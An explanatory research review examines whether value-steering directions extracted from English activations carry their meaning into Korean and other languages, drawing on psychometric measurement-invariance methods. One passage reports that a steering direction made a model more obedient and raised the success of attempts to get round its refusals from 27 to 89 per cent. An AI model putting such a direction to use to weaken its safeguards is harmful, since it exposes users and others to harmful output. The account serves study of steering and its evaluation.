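# Whether value steering keeps its meaning across languages and cultures

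## What value steering does and why language might change it

Value steering changes the values a language model appears to hold by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing its trained parameters. A researcher finds the pattern of activity associated with a value such as benevolence, then adds more of that pattern while the model writes its answer. The pattern usually comes from text in a single language, most often English, but people use the same models in dozens of languages.

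In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found patterns for ten values, including benevolence, in English text and added each one while a model answered in Korean. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. It filled in a Korean translation of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people and asks respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they resemble each one. Averaged over the ten values, the steered value's score rose by 1.29 points when the pattern came from the model's unprompted answers and by 1.95 points when it came from answers written under an instruction to prioritise the value.

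The rise shows that something found in English affects Korean answers, but not what that something is. The model may have become more benevolent in a sense that a Korean reader would recognise, or it may only have become more likely to agree with flattering descriptions. There is some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted pattern from the prompted one and found that the remainder pointed in a broadly similar direction for all ten values. Adding the average remainder made the model more obedient in general, and on one set of harmful requests it raised the success rate of attempts to get round the model's refusals from 27 to 89 per cent. When they removed from each prompted pattern whatever it had in common with the unprompted one, the Korean questionnaire score still rose by 1.96 points, as much as before. In free-form Korean answers,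 the same operation cut the rise from 0.78 to 0.57 on a ten-point scale, so the effect of what remains depends on the format of the test. The remaining patterns also contain vocabulary specific to each value, so obedience is probably not the whole explanation.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they compare questionnaire scores between countries. They handle it by testing for measurement invariance, using increasingly strict checks on whether a score means the same thing in every group.

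### How the intervention works

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B). The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running sum is what Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, and most of the field call the residual stream. For layer *l* the sum is

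h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and f(l) from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. A neuron, in most of this work, is one unit inside the MLP. It computes a single number from the incoming vector, its activation, and adds its own fixed output vector multiplied by that number. Every later layer takes the running sum as its input, so a change at layer 14 affects everything after layer 14.

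The usual recipe for finding a value direction is the difference in means. Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening queries from real conversations with chatbots and had the model answer them. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not. For each answer they averaged the residual-stream vector at a given layer over all the tokens, and then they took the average over each group:

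v = (mean activation on text expressing the value) − (mean activation on text that does not)

Whatever the two groups share, such as grammar or typical length, largely cancels in the subtraction, provided that the groups are big and varied. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + αv

A larger steering strength, α, raises the value score further but also damages the model. Han and colleagues chose α = 4, the largest setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU, an English test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points. The same setting may do more harm in Korean.

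A toy model with two numbers per token makes the arithmetic visible. Let English text that expresses benevolence average (3, 1) and text that does not average (1, 2). The value direction is then v = (2, −1). While answering a Korean question the model reaches h = (0.5, 2), and with α = 0.5 the steered vector is

h′ = (0.5, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1.5, 1.5)

This step is the same in every language, but the remaining layers can process the shifted vector differently depending on the language. Suppose they compute a benevolence score as a weighted sum, with weights (1, 0) when the conversation is in English and (0.6, 0.8) when it is in Korean. Each unit of α then adds 2 points to the English score and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 points to the Korean one. This change per unit is the steering slope, and here it is five times as large in English as in Korean, although the researcher did the same thing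 in both. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows how a difference between languages can arise in the layers after the steering step.

Papers measure steering strength on different scales. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards twelve Chinese Social Values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. They divide the direction by its length before adding it. The toy vector (2, −1) has a length of about 2.24, so at α = 1 their method moves the model less than half as far as the plain recipe does.

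Researchers can also steer without adding a direction. In steering by neuron, the researcher multiplies only the activations of selected value neurons by some factor. In steering by sparse-autoencoder feature, a separately trained network rewrites the activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, and the researcher turns one or more of those features up or down. The choice of method affects how well steering transfers across languages, because adding a direction changes the residual stream whatever the model was doing, while multiplying a neuron that stays near zero on Korean text has almost no effect.

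### The Schwartz value circle

Much of the work on value steering uses a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory names ten basic values that recur across cultures. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so self-direction and universalism, at opposite ends of the table, are next to each other on the circle.

| Value | What it prizes |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
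| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social expectations |
| Tradition | The customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
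| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, such as benevolence and universalism, or power and achievement. Values on opposite sides conflict, such as benevolence and achievement, or self-direction and conformity. A direction that acts on benevolence should therefore also raise universalism a little and lower achievement and power. If it raises all ten scores, it is probably acting on something other than benevolence.

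English tests give the prediction some support. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text adventure games, Han and colleagues found that their unprompted power direction increased power-seeking by 6.6 per cent and that the benevolence direction reduced it by 3.2 per cent. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that extraction methods based on the distribution of a model's activity keep the relations that Schwartz's theory predicts. Methods that aim at a target behaviour produce it about as often but shift related values unpredictably. A researcher who looked only at the benevolence score would miss this difference. The study leaves open whether these relations hold in other languages.

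### Why an English direction might work in Korean

The case for transfer depends on the idea that multilingual models process meaning in a form that several languages share. In this view, they do so in their middle layers, while the layers near the input and output deal with a particular language.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tested this picture on small models trained for the study on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the data. The study used cross-layer transcoders, which break a model's activity into features and follow them from layer to layer. An entropy score measured how evenly each feature fired across the five languages, from 0 if it fired in only one to 1 if it fired equally in all five. In the twelve-layer models, the score was low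 in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English, so the shared features in the middle layers are not simply English ones. The pattern did not appear in models with only four layers.

Other groups have found similar results with other tools. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in two models with eight billion parameters, the similarity between English sentences and their translations, including Korean ones, peaks in the middle layers. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If that trend continues,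 experiments on small open models may understate how well steering transfers in large ones.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used intervention, which gives stronger evidence than similarity. They averaged a model's activations for "mill" from several translation tasks, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The model produced *moulin*, French for "mill". An idea taken from one set of languages can thus change the output in another. This is close to what cross-language steering requires, although a concrete noun is an easier case than a value.

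The layers where steering works best are also consistent with this. Han and colleagues found that, for nearly every value, steering Qwen2.5-7B worked best somewhere between layers 12 and 15 of its 28.

### Why it might fail

Sharing in the middle layers is a matter of degree. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran parallel sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B and tested whether each was closer to its own language's average position than to those of the other languages. At layer 8 of 16, where the shared space should be, at least 98 per cent of the sentences were. Harrasse and colleagues had found their curve in the same model. The two results are compatible if each language has its own offset inside a common space, and an offset alone would not change a value direction. If Korean activations were English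 ones plus some constant c, then c would appear in both averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Transfer could fail if the languages differ in more than an offset, so that the direction from "not benevolent" to "benevolent" is different in Korean or the distance is much shorter.

Some evidence suggests that this can happen. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on the same English documents but with different second languages. The second language changed the position of English concepts in the models' representations, most of all in the middle layers, and the change was present from the first saved checkpoint. Models also differ greatly in how much their features overlap across languages. When Bogdanov and Huang gave models the same mathematics problems in six languages, the overlap between languages was 87 to 96 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and only 4 to 6 per cent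 in Llama-3.2-3B. They also trained an autoencoder to make the features more similar across languages. Similarity increased in almost every case, but in several models swapping feature values between languages did not become reliably less disruptive. A Korean direction that resembles the English one may therefore still have a different effect.

Unequal training data is the most obvious cause of such gaps. Körner and colleagues studied EuroLLM, a model whose main training phase used text that was half English and only about one per cent each Estonian and Finnish. How well a language aligned with the shared space depended on its share of that text. The way a model splits words adds to the problem. Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic words often broke into small fragments, so the first layers were occupied with putting them back together. In value steering itself, the procedure that raised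 Korean scores in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered them in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Translation can change what a test measures even when the model behaves perfectly. The French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife", and Körner and colleagues found that some apparent improvements in translation were only switches from one sense of a word to another. Value words are even harder to translate. Schwartz uses "benevolence" to mean care for people one is close to, while the everyday English word also covers care for strangers. A translator who chooses a word for charity asks a different question from one who chooses a word for devotion to family.

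Even when two languages have matching words for a value, their speakers can have different norms for acting on it. In one of Han and colleagues' dilemmas, a team leader, Emily, must decide whether to ask a colleague with troubles at home to work extra hours before a deadline. The unsteered model suggested a private talk and flexible arrangements. Steered towards benevolence, it ruled out asking him at all. Some readers who agree that benevolence matters would still call that answer inconsiderate to the rest of the team if they had to work those hours instead.

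### Language and culture

That last disagreement is about culture, which is different from language. A language is a system of words and grammar, and a culture is the customs, knowledge and expectations that a group of people share. Mexico and Spain share Spanish, while Switzerland has four national languages. An experiment can therefore vary one and keep the other fixed. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) varied the culture, using multiple-choice questions in English about everyday life in 16 countries. They found that fewer than one per cent of neurons supported cultural understanding, and that suppressing those neurons cut scores on cultural tests by up to 30 per cent but barely affected scores on general language tests. The steering studies instead vary the language and keep the cultural content fixed. Xu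 and colleagues built their dilemmas from reports in the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* and translated them into five other languages, so the Spanish version still describes life in China. Han and colleagues' Korean questionnaire is also a translation, so its results are evidence of how a model answers in Korean, but they provide little evidence of whether people in Seoul would recognise the steered answers as benevolent.

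## Three levels of invariance and what each means for a steered model

Suppose steering raises a model's benevolence score by 1.0 point on an English questionnaire and by 0.7 on the Korean translation. Steering may have changed the model less in Korean, or the Korean questions may be less sensitive to the same change. The formal definition of measurement invariance gives the conditions a questionnaire must meet before we can interpret a difference in scores as a difference in values.

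### The definition and the factor model

Most later work uses the definition that Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took over from Mellenbergh. Let X be the observed scores, W the construct they measure, and V the characteristic that sorts respondents into groups, such as country or language. The scores are measurement invariant with respect to V if

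F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v

where F is the distribution of the scores and the bar means "given". In words, people who are equally benevolent have the same chance of giving any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Knowing that a respondent is Korean may help to predict how benevolent she is. For someone who already knows how benevolent she is, her nationality should be no further help in predicting her answers. The groups can differ in average benevolence by any amount without breaking this condition.

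Meredith's own data include a violation of invariance. In his sample, 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old, took twelve cognitive tests. Men and women differed on a test of general information in a way that the abilities the tests measure in common could not explain, and Meredith attributed this to the men's better education. A man and a woman of equal ability would therefore get different scores on that test.

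The definition covers the spread of the answers as well as their average. If one group's answers are noisier, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of passing a cut-off, which Meredith considered unfair. A finding of invariance holds only for the groups the researcher compared. Invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance once each sex is divided by age, and a questionnaire that works alike in English and Korean may work differently in polite and casual Korean.

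Nobody observes benevolence directly, so researchers test the definition through a model of how it produces answers. For item i and a respondent in group g, the factor model is

x(i,g) = τ(i,g) + λ(i,g) ξ + ε(i,g)

Here x is the score on the item, ξ (xi) is the respondent's level of the construct, and ε is an error term for everything else that affects the answer. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the score rises per unit of the construct. The intercept τ (tau) is the score when ξ is zero, where zero is a fixed reference level. A vague translation would lower the loading, because answers would depend less on benevolence. A norm against praising oneself would lower the intercept, because respondents would all mark themselves down by about the same amount.

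The three levels of invariance hold progressively more of this model equal across groups. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) lists the comparisons that each level permits in a survey. The last column of the table adapts that list to steering.

| Level | What is equal in every group | Comparison in a survey | Comparison for a steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
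| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | None | Only whether steering moves the expected items in the expected direction |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | Associations, such as how much benevolence rises with age | How far one unit of steering moves the value |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | Averages | How strongly the model holds the value, before or after steering |

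A strict level also requires equal error variances. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies leave it out because it does not affect comparisons of averages or associations. It matters more when a decision depends on a cut-off. If a steered model refuses a request whenever an internal score passes a threshold, noisier processing in Korean will change how often it refuses, even if the average score is the same as in English.

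### How survey researchers test the levels

The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Two benevolence items tend to rise and fall together across respondents because both depend on ξ, and the strength of the link depends on their loadings. Within one group, the model implies

covariance of items i and j = λ(i) λ(j) ψ

mean of item i = τ(i) + λ(i) κ

where ψ (psi) is the variance of the construct in that group and κ (kappa) is its average. A program searches for the parameters that come closest to reproducing the observed means and covariances in all groups at once.

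The researcher first fits a model in which the same items belong to the same constructs in every group, but the loadings and intercepts can differ. If the model fits well and the loadings are large enough, configural invariance holds. The researcher then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and after that the intercepts as well. Each restriction makes the fit worse, and whether that level of invariance holds depends on how much worse.

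The most common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is near 1 for a model that fits well and near 0 for one that fits no better than treating the items as unrelated. By convention, a level of invariance holds if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 from the level below. If the CFI goes from 0.950 to 0.945 with equal loadings and then to 0.900 with equal intercepts, the researcher accepts metric invariance and rejects scalar invariance. The older chi-square test is less popular because in large samples it rejects models over trivial differences.

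The cut-off is a matter of judgement. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a limit of 0.002 worked well on data simulated to violate invariance. By that standard, the fall of 0.005 in the example would count against equal loadings. Other indices have their own limits, and *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, notes that there is no consensus on which index or limit to use. Many of the common limits come from a few simulations with two groups, so applying them to twenty languages is extrapolation.

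Full scalar invariance is rare in surveys. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008), for example, rejected it for Schwartz's values across 20 countries. Researchers relax this requirement in two main ways.

Partial invariance keeps the parameters of some items equal across groups and lets the rest differ. At least two items per construct need equal loadings, and equal intercepts too if the aim is to compare averages. These anchor items put the groups on one scale. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) used mood ratings from Minnesota and China to show that two groups can be compared on the same trait even when some items work differently between them. It is less clear how many invariant items are needed. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a few studies found partial invariance insufficient, while a more detailed simulation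 from 2019 found it sufficient under a range of conditions.

Approximate invariance lets every item differ slightly between groups. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes in advance that the difference between two groups' loadings comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance, such as 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so most differences should be smaller than 0.2. Loadings of 1.0 in English and 0.7 in Korean would differ by three standard deviations, far more than the assumption allows for. The method suits many small differences that cancel out. When one difference is large, the method pulls that item's loadings towards the average and pushes the other items' loadings in the opposite direction. A related method, alignment, assumes that most parameters are equal and a few are very different, and looks for the solution closest to that pattern.

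### Carrying the model over to steering

The step from survey respondents to a steered model is an adaptation made here and not an established psychometric method. Let κ(g) be the unsteered model's level of the value in language g, and let γ(g) (gamma) be the distance that one unit of steering moves it. At steering strength α, the model's level of the value is ξ = κ + γα. Putting this into the factor model and averaging out the error gives

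expected score = (τ + λκ) + (λγ) α

The first bracket is the baseline and the second is the steering slope. Metric invariance concerns only the loadings, which are properties of the test. Steering works equally well in two languages if γ is also the same in both, and a questionnaire with equal loadings may well show that γ differs.

The equation assumes that the score rises in a straight line, which cannot continue up to the end of a six-point scale. It also assumes that steering affects the answers only by changing the value. This is Meredith's condition with steering strength in place of V. A model that is equally benevolent with and without steering should give the same answers either way. A direction that also makes the model more obedient, as the prompted directions of Han and colleagues did, can break this condition by making the model agree more with whatever it reads. The slope then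 becomes λγ + δ, where δ (delta) is the extra agreement per unit of steering.

Items worded in opposite directions can separate steering's effect on benevolence, γ, from the agreement it adds, δ. If one item has a loading of 1, the reversed item has a loading of −1, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the slopes are 0.7 and −0.3. Half their difference is γ, and half their sum is δ. This works only if the two items are equally sensitive to benevolence and steering adds the same amount of agreement to both.

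### Why a single slope is ambiguous

An evaluator observes the slope, which is the product of the loading and γ, but cannot determine either factor from the slope alone. In the example at the start of this section, where the steering strength is 2, the slope is 0.50 in English and 0.35 in Korean. Two quite different situations would produce the Korean slope.

| | Loading (λ) | Effect of steering on the value (γ) | Slope (λγ) |
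|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Korean, if the item is less sensitive | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Korean, if steering is weaker | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Repeating the test measures 0.35 more precisely, but doesn't show whether steering is weaker in Korean or the item is less sensitive. An engineer who wants the Korean score to rise as much as the English one would increase the steering strength from 2 to about 2.86. This correction is right if steering is weaker in Korean. But if the item is less sensitive, the model moves by 1.43 units of benevolence in Korean and 1.0 in English, so the correction creates a real difference between the languages where previously only the questionnaire scores differed.

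Baselines are even harder to interpret because each depends on three quantities. Suppose the English baseline is 4.0, from an intercept of 2 plus a loading of 1 times a level of 2. A Korean baseline of 3.4 could come from a lower level (1.4), a lower intercept (1.4) or a lower loading (0.7).

Survey researchers have the same problem. If all the Korean loadings were twice as large and Koreans varied half as much in benevolence, the covariances would be the same. Researchers usually solve this by convention, fixing one item's loading at 1 in every group and expressing everything else relative to it. A test of metric invariance can therefore detect differences in the ratios between loadings, but not a change that scales all of them equally.

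Several items are more informative than one, but their slopes still cannot establish whether the steering or the translation is responsible for a difference. Take three items with English slopes of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60. If the Korean slopes are 0.35, 0.28 and 0.42, each is 70 per cent of its English value. Weaker steering would explain this with a single change, but so would a translation that made every item equally less sensitive. If the Korean slopes are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60, only the first has changed, and the natural conclusion is that the first item is poorly translated. But the same slopes could also arise, by a strange coincidence, if steering were weaker in Korean (γ = 0.35), the first item's loading were unchanged, and the loadings of the other two had risen by about 43 per cent.

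An anchor item is one that the evaluator assumes, with good reason, to be equally sensitive in both languages. Under that assumption, the ratio of the item's two slopes equals the ratio of the two values of γ. The assumption needs support from evidence other than the slopes. For instance, bilingual people could answer both versions, or translators could agree that a concrete item about helping a neighbour move house has a close equivalent. Choosing items because their slopes match and then reporting that steering transfers perfectly would be circular.

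Loadings from human surveys may not be valid anchors for models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies Meredith's definition to people and language models as two groups and argues that a test calibrated on people has no established meaning for a model until someone has tested its loadings again. This objection is weaker when the evaluator compares one model with itself in two languages. That comparison can be consistent even if the construct is not quite human benevolence, though the evaluator should then be careful about calling it "benevolence".

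A second instrument helps because its loadings are different. Suppose human raters score the model's free-form advice for benevolence, and the slope of their ratings is 0.80 in English. If the slope is 0.56 in Korean, it has also fallen to 70 per cent, and weaker steering becomes the more plausible explanation, since two unrelated tests would otherwise have had to lose the same share of their sensitivity. If it is still 0.80, the problem is more likely to be in the questionnaire. This works only if the two instruments are independent. A questionnaire and a set of dilemmas translated by the same person may both use the same wrong word for benevolence.

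The evaluator can also compare steering with another way of changing the value, such as an instruction to put friends' welfare first. Both effects on an item's score are multiplied by the item's loading, so the loading cancels when one effect is divided by the other. If steering raises the score half as much as the instruction does in both languages, a small Korean slope can be explained by the item being less sensitive in Korean. The other possible explanation is that steering and the instruction are both weaker in Korean by the same proportion.

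### One model is one respondent

Factor analysis estimates loadings from how answers vary together across many respondents, but a language model is a single respondent. With randomness turned off, it gives the same answers every time. With randomness on, its answers vary, but if each question is asked in a separate conversation, its answer to one benevolence item in a given run is unrelated to its answer to the next item. This variation is all error, so there are no loadings to estimate. Something else has to vary in place of respondents. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), for example, uses as its sample repeated runs of a questionnaire on 19 values, with runs that differ in persona, name or random sampling.

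Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to create variation in a model's answers, but much of that variation has nothing to do with values. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires. They combined five different personas with equivalent versions of the persona wording, the instructions, the items and the symbols for the answer options. In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, these meaningless changes accounted for more than half of the variation that the design could explain. A factor analysis of such data could easily produce a factor that reflects a preference for an option symbol, such as the letter B, rather than a value.

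*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is, whatever the prompt. If a model refuses an item in one language but answers it in the other, the two versions of the questionnaire no longer contain the same items, and the comparison fails at the configural level.

Personas come closer to a sample of people. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used them to create as much variation as possible and cites evidence that they explain a sizeable share of the differences in a model's questionnaire answers. But this variation may not resemble the variation among real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 31 models descriptions of 30 real people as personas, drew 20 answers for each person, and compared them with the people's own answers. In 29 of the models, the personas differed less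 from one another than the real people did. The average correlation between a persona's answer and the real person's was 0.05. The models often inferred the answer from a single detail. For example, someone who had described certain changes as irrelevant to her was portrayed as disliking change.

Richer personas do better at the level of the whole group. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) put the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire into prompts, one student at a time, and had models predict each student's answers to six others. The larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations between traits but exaggerated it. In models with at least seven billion parameters, the correlations were 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as the human ones, even after a correction for unreliable human answers. Loadings estimated from such personas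 could therefore be too high, and if the exaggeration were greater in English than in Chinese, it would look like a failure of metric invariance. A more basic objection is that personas reveal how a model represents the differences between people, which may be unrelated to the values it expresses when nobody has given it a role.

Using many models as respondents avoids role-play, but the loadings would then describe how models differ from one another, while the evaluator wants to know how one model responds to steering. The differences between models may also have little to do with values. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found one dominant dimension of variation among 50 models across 45 questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes work by Meyer and colleagues in which response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance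 in the answers of 56 models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people. A factor analysis of such a sample would mostly pick up response bias.

For an evaluator of steering, the best choice is usually to vary the steering strength. The evaluator knows the dose exactly, and it is the same intervention whose effect is in question. It has a catch that is easy to overlook, however. If every item responds to α in a straight line, then

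covariance of items i and j = slope(i) × slope(j) × variance of α

and a model with one factor fits perfectly, whatever the direction does. A direction that only made the model more obedient would pass as well as one for benevolence. Good fit is therefore no evidence of a shared construct when only the strength of a single direction varies. The evidence has to come from which items move and in what proportion, and from steering along several value directions to see whether each has its own pattern.

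In an exploratory experiment, Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 8B Instruct along directions for 16 traits and recorded how its answers to every trait's items changed. After they removed shifts that affected everything, the pattern of changes correlated at 0.28 with the human pattern. A different method of finding directions gave 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The results also depended on the layer. Specific effects are thus measurable, but they were weak in this experiment, so an evaluator should not expect clean loadings.

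Prompts and personas are still useful as repetitions. An evaluator can write 50 versions of a test, translate each one, and estimate a slope for every version in both languages. The spread of the 50 slopes in each language shows how much the result depends on wording. Collecting ten thousand answers to one version would give a very small margin of error, but only for that version.

### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

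Some survey researchers think the procedure sets the wrong standard. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argue that much non-invariance is a mathematical effect of answer scales having a lowest and a highest option. In a country where almost everyone chooses the highest, answers can hardly vary, so the correlations between items shrink and the loadings change, even though people there may understand the items exactly as others do. They conclude that failed invariance tests are weak evidence of differences in meaning, and that researchers should instead check whether a construct relates to other variables as theory predicts.

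Suppose a model's baseline score on a six-point scale is 3.5 in English and 5.2 in Korean, and steering pushes both up by the equivalent of 1.5 points. The English score reaches 5.0, but the Korean score stops at the maximum of 6, a rise of 0.8. The Korean slope therefore appears to be about half the English one, although nothing is wrong with the translation or the steering direction.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can deal with scores near the end of a scale. These models treat each answer as a rough reading of a continuous quantity. An evaluator of steering, unlike a survey researcher, can also steer the Korean model downwards first and then measure both slopes over the same part of the scale. If the difference between the slopes disappears, the ceiling caused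 it.

The two sides also disagree about what a value score is. In the usual factor model, benevolence causes the answers, so the items should rise and fall together. Welzel and colleagues see a value index as made up of its items, as a cost-of-living index is made up of prices, so the items need not move together. Meuleman and colleagues object that this view has been given too little theoretical justification. Steering studies mostly assume the causal view, since they look for one direction that changes many answers. If a Korean direction changed some benevolence items but not others, both the causal view and the translation would be in doubt.

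Links with other variables are a weaker safeguard than Welzel and colleagues suggest. Meuleman and colleagues point out that comparing such links across countries already assumes that the measurements are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, share some of the doubts about relying narrowly on factor analysis, but they argue that scores can show the expected correlations and still be systematically biased. For example, adding one point to every Korean score would leave all correlations within Korea unchanged but make comparisons of its average with other countries' wrong. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answer both critics in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. This is a possible cause, but whether it or a difference in meaning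 explains the non-invariance remains an open question in each case.

A more radical criticism holds that researchers can compare groups even when the items behave differently across them. Medical researchers report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others, and survey researchers can likewise report the average difference over a fixed set of items. On this view, partial invariance may make comparisons worse. If researchers free different items for different pairs of countries, they compare Poland with Germany on different questions than they use to compare Poland with Austria. With only a few items, they also cannot tell from the data whether one item is far off or all of them are slightly off, so choosing a method means assuming an answer.

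The three items from earlier show how much the estimated strength of steering depends on that choice. Their slopes were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 in English and 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60 in Korean. With the two unchanged items as anchors, steering is as strong in Korean as in English. With the first item as the anchor, it is 70 per cent as strong. The average over all three items gives 90 per cent. An evaluator who only wants to know how steering changes the average score on this test can report the 90 per cent and doesn't need invariance. Someone who claims that steering changes benevolence itself by the same amount in both languages has to defend the choice of anchors and, without a good defence, should report the whole range from 70 to 100 per cent.

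Passing an invariance test does not remove the need for this kind of argument. If a habit of answering shifts every Korean item in proportion to its loading, the test cannot distinguish it from a real difference in benevolence. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes treating invariance as a causal matter, so that it fails when group membership affects an answer by some route other than the construct. This approach is more practical with steering than in surveys. A researcher cannot assign a person a different level of benevolence or native language, but an evaluator can change the steering strength, the language and the wording of an item one at a time and see which of them moves the score.

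## Choosing a value and building matched test material

To compare steering in English and Korean, an evaluator needs a value that people in different countries can report on the same scale. If a questionnaire doesn't measure people in different countries the same way, there is little reason to expect it to put a model's English and Korean answers on one scale.

### Values that hold up among people

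*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. The revised questionnaire measures 19 values with three items each. It divides six of the ten values on Schwartz's circle into narrower ones and adds humility and face (protecting one's public image). Benevolence, for example, is divided into caring (devotion to the welfare of people one is close to) and dependability (being someone they can rely on).

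They grouped neighbouring values into four families and tested each family at the three levels of invariance. The table gives the comparative fit index, which had to be at least 0.90 at the configural level and, by the usual limit, could fall by no more than about 0.01 from each level to the next.

| Family | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism, humility) | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
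| Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation (security, conformity, tradition, face) | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (achievement, power) | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Requiring equal loadings barely worsened the fit of the first three families. Requiring equal intercepts worsened it by 0.07 to 0.12, so scalar invariance failed in every family. The self-enhancement model missed the limit on a second fit index even at the configural level. Once the model allowed for two pairs of items with very similar wording, it passed at that level and narrowly missed at the metric level. It fitted worst in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity distinguish less sharply between wealth, control over others and success.

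A test of a model cannot be expected to do better than the questionnaire it borrows. The data from human respondents to this questionnaire support comparing across languages how far steering moves a value, but not how strongly the model holds that value before steering. However, the human samples differed in ways that can make intercepts unequal. Their average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa, and some people answered on paper and others online. These differences do not arise when one model answers in two languages, so its intercepts could be equal, but the evaluator has to demonstrate that they are.

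Some values have proved more comparable across countries than others. In *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (2014), Cieciuch, Davidov, Vecchione and colleagues tested an earlier draft of the 19-value questionnaire in eight countries, and ten values reached scalar invariance across nearly all of them. In a companion paper, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014), Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues report the results for individual values. Caring had equal intercepts in seven countries and partly equal ones in Finland, while dependability failed in all eight. A single benevolence score therefore combines a part that researchers could compare between these countries with one they could not. Tradition and both kinds of conformity also failed in all eight countries, which is a problem because an evaluator might particularly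 expect cultures to differ on these values.

Cieciuch and colleagues then applied the approximate method to the same data in the companion paper, and all 19 values passed. Three of them (stimulation, achievement and humility) passed only after the researchers doubled the variance they allowed between countries, from 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers ask whether limits of this size are too liberal.

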